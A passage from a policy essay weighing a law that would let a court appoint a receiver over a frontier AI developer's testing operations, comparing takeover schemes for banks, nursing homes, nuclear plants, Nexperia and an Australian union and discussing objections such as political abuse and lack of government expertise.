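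A US law that named one developer would face a challenge under the Constitution's ban on bills of attainder, laws that punish particular people without a trial. It might survive, because in *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services* (1977) the Supreme Court upheld a law that gave the government control of Richard Nixon's presidential papers, finding that Congress had a good reason other than punishing him. Congress would be safer writing a law that covers all frontier developers and letting a court apply it to one of them.

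The takeover of the Australian union still faced problems after the court victory. Irving resigned in April 2026, having reported death threats. By November, 151 of the 320 people who worked for the union when he arrived had been sacked. His successor, Michael Crosby, said that former leaders were still causing trouble and had made it less likely that five years would be enough, according to The Queenslander's *‘It’s a disaster’* (2026). The act does not provide for an extension, so Parliament would have to pass another law if Crosby needed more time after August 2029.

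### What an AI statute would have to settle

| Scheme | Trigger | Who decides | What the outsider controls | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National banks | One of 13 grounds, including wilful violation of a final order | Comptroller of the Currency | The whole bank, unless the appointment is narrower | Return to the owners, sale or closure |
| Nursing homes | Serious failings in care | CMS or the state | Staff, money and procedures | Lasting compliance, or loss of federal funding |
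| Nuclear plants | Licence revoked, but the plant is still needed | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Operation of the plant | The need passes, or a new licence takes effect |
| British steel | Equipment at risk of falling out of use | Minister | Use of the equipment | The minister withdraws the direction |
| Nexperia, minister's order | Threat to the supply of essential goods | Minister | Nothing directly, but the minister has a veto | One year at most |
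| Nexperia, court measures | Sound reasons to doubt the management | Enterprise Chamber | A deciding board vote and nearly all the shareholder votes | The court lifts the measures |
| CFMEU | The public interest | Minister | One whole division | Five years, or sooner if the administrator asks |

The best trigger for an AI law is the one in banking law, wilful violation of a final order. A "public interest" trigger is too vague when politicians may have other reasons to dislike the company. If the law required an accident first, the takeover would come too late. Emergencies that arise before there is any order to violate need a quicker and simpler power, such as the suspension orders in the FRONTIER Act.

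A court should decide whether to order a takeover, at the regulator's request. The Comptroller's power to act alone makes sense in a bank run but in few other cases. The law could require the judge to rule within, say, two weeks, and the test systems to stay switched off until then.

The function that the receiver takes over would be harder to define. The Australian act could refer to a division that the union's rulebook already described. An AI developer has no such rulebook, so the law would do better to describe the activity, such as running unreleased models, and cover whoever does it. The Australian act has a helpful rule for shared property, which gives the administrator control of anything that the division "solely or predominantly used". Under that rule, the board would keep a computer cluster that is used for tests a third of the time, so the receiver would also need the right to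 inspect it.

The nursing home rules are a good model for the receiver's powers because they cover staff, money and procedures, and tie all three to correcting specific failings. They also handle refusal sensibly. Under a similar rule, a developer that refused to admit the receiver could lose all permission to run unreleased models, which would be simpler than having marshals enter a data centre by force.

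Five years is too long for a receivership over testing, because a developer may replace its best model several times in one year. The 12-month limit and early exit in the example California order would fit better. The company should also be able to ask the judge to end the receivership. The Australian union has to wait for the person running it to suggest this.

The company would need a way to appeal the takeover itself, as well as quick rulings on the receiver's individual decisions. Nursing homes cannot contest the choice of remedy, and the same rule would be unfair to a developer that had offered to stop testing instead of being taken over.

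Compensation is the easiest point to settle. The Australian clause requires no payment if a takeover doesn't acquire property, and it defeated one of the four challenges to the law. A similar American clause could defeat takings challenges. The developer should pay the receiver's ordinary costs, as nursing homes and the CFMEU do.

None of these schemes had to protect anything as easy to steal as model weights. A judge's order can limit what the receiver copies or discloses, but an AI law could also make leaks a crime. The law would also need a rule on conflicts of interest. The nursing home rule excludes anyone who worked at the home in the past two years. Applied to an AI developer, it would exclude some of the few people who understand the developer's systems. A ban on holding shares in the company or its rivals might be more realistic.

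### Proposals for AI companies

The best-known American proposals go well beyond a targeted receivership. In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, published a model bill to license frontier AI. In an emergency, the bill would let the head of a new agency take possession of particular sites and equipment. This would help contain a dangerous model but do little to reform the company that built it. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the FTC, called the bill the most authoritarian piece of technology legislation he had ever read.

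Others have suggested that the state should own the technology. Charles Jennings, a former AI executive, argued for nationalisation in Politico in 2023. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 that would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems and draw up options for Congress, including nationalisation, in case superintelligence seemed likely.

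A receivership over testing would be a far smaller step than any of these and would leave the owners in place. But its supporters would still have to answer most of the objections that Chilson and others raise to giving officials this kind of power.

### The case against

The most serious objection is that a government could use the power against its enemies. A judge has found that officials retaliated against Anthropic for its speech in 2026. If those officials had been able to install a manager at the company, they could have threatened that too. Narrow grounds for a takeover and a required court decision would make abuse harder, but they would not stop an administration from enforcing safety orders strictly against one developer and ignoring the same violations at another. The law should therefore let a judge refuse a takeover if the company can show that it was singled out in this way.

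Investors might also put less money into companies that the state can take over. Wingtech's losses will not reassure them, although Wingtech lost control of its whole subsidiary during a trade dispute, which is much worse than losing control of a test network. People still buy shares in American banks, whose regulators have had stronger powers for generations. A clear law might help a little, because investors would know in advance what could trigger a takeover, whereas under California's Unfair Competition Law they would have to guess.

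The third objection, that the government lacks the expertise, is harder to answer. When a nursing home fails, other experienced administrators are available. At the largest banks, federal examiners work on site all year, so the regulator knows the business before it has to take over. No government has a comparable group inside the AI developers. An AI statute would have to create one, with salaries competitive with the industry's, and Congress would have to fund it for years before anyone needed a receiver.
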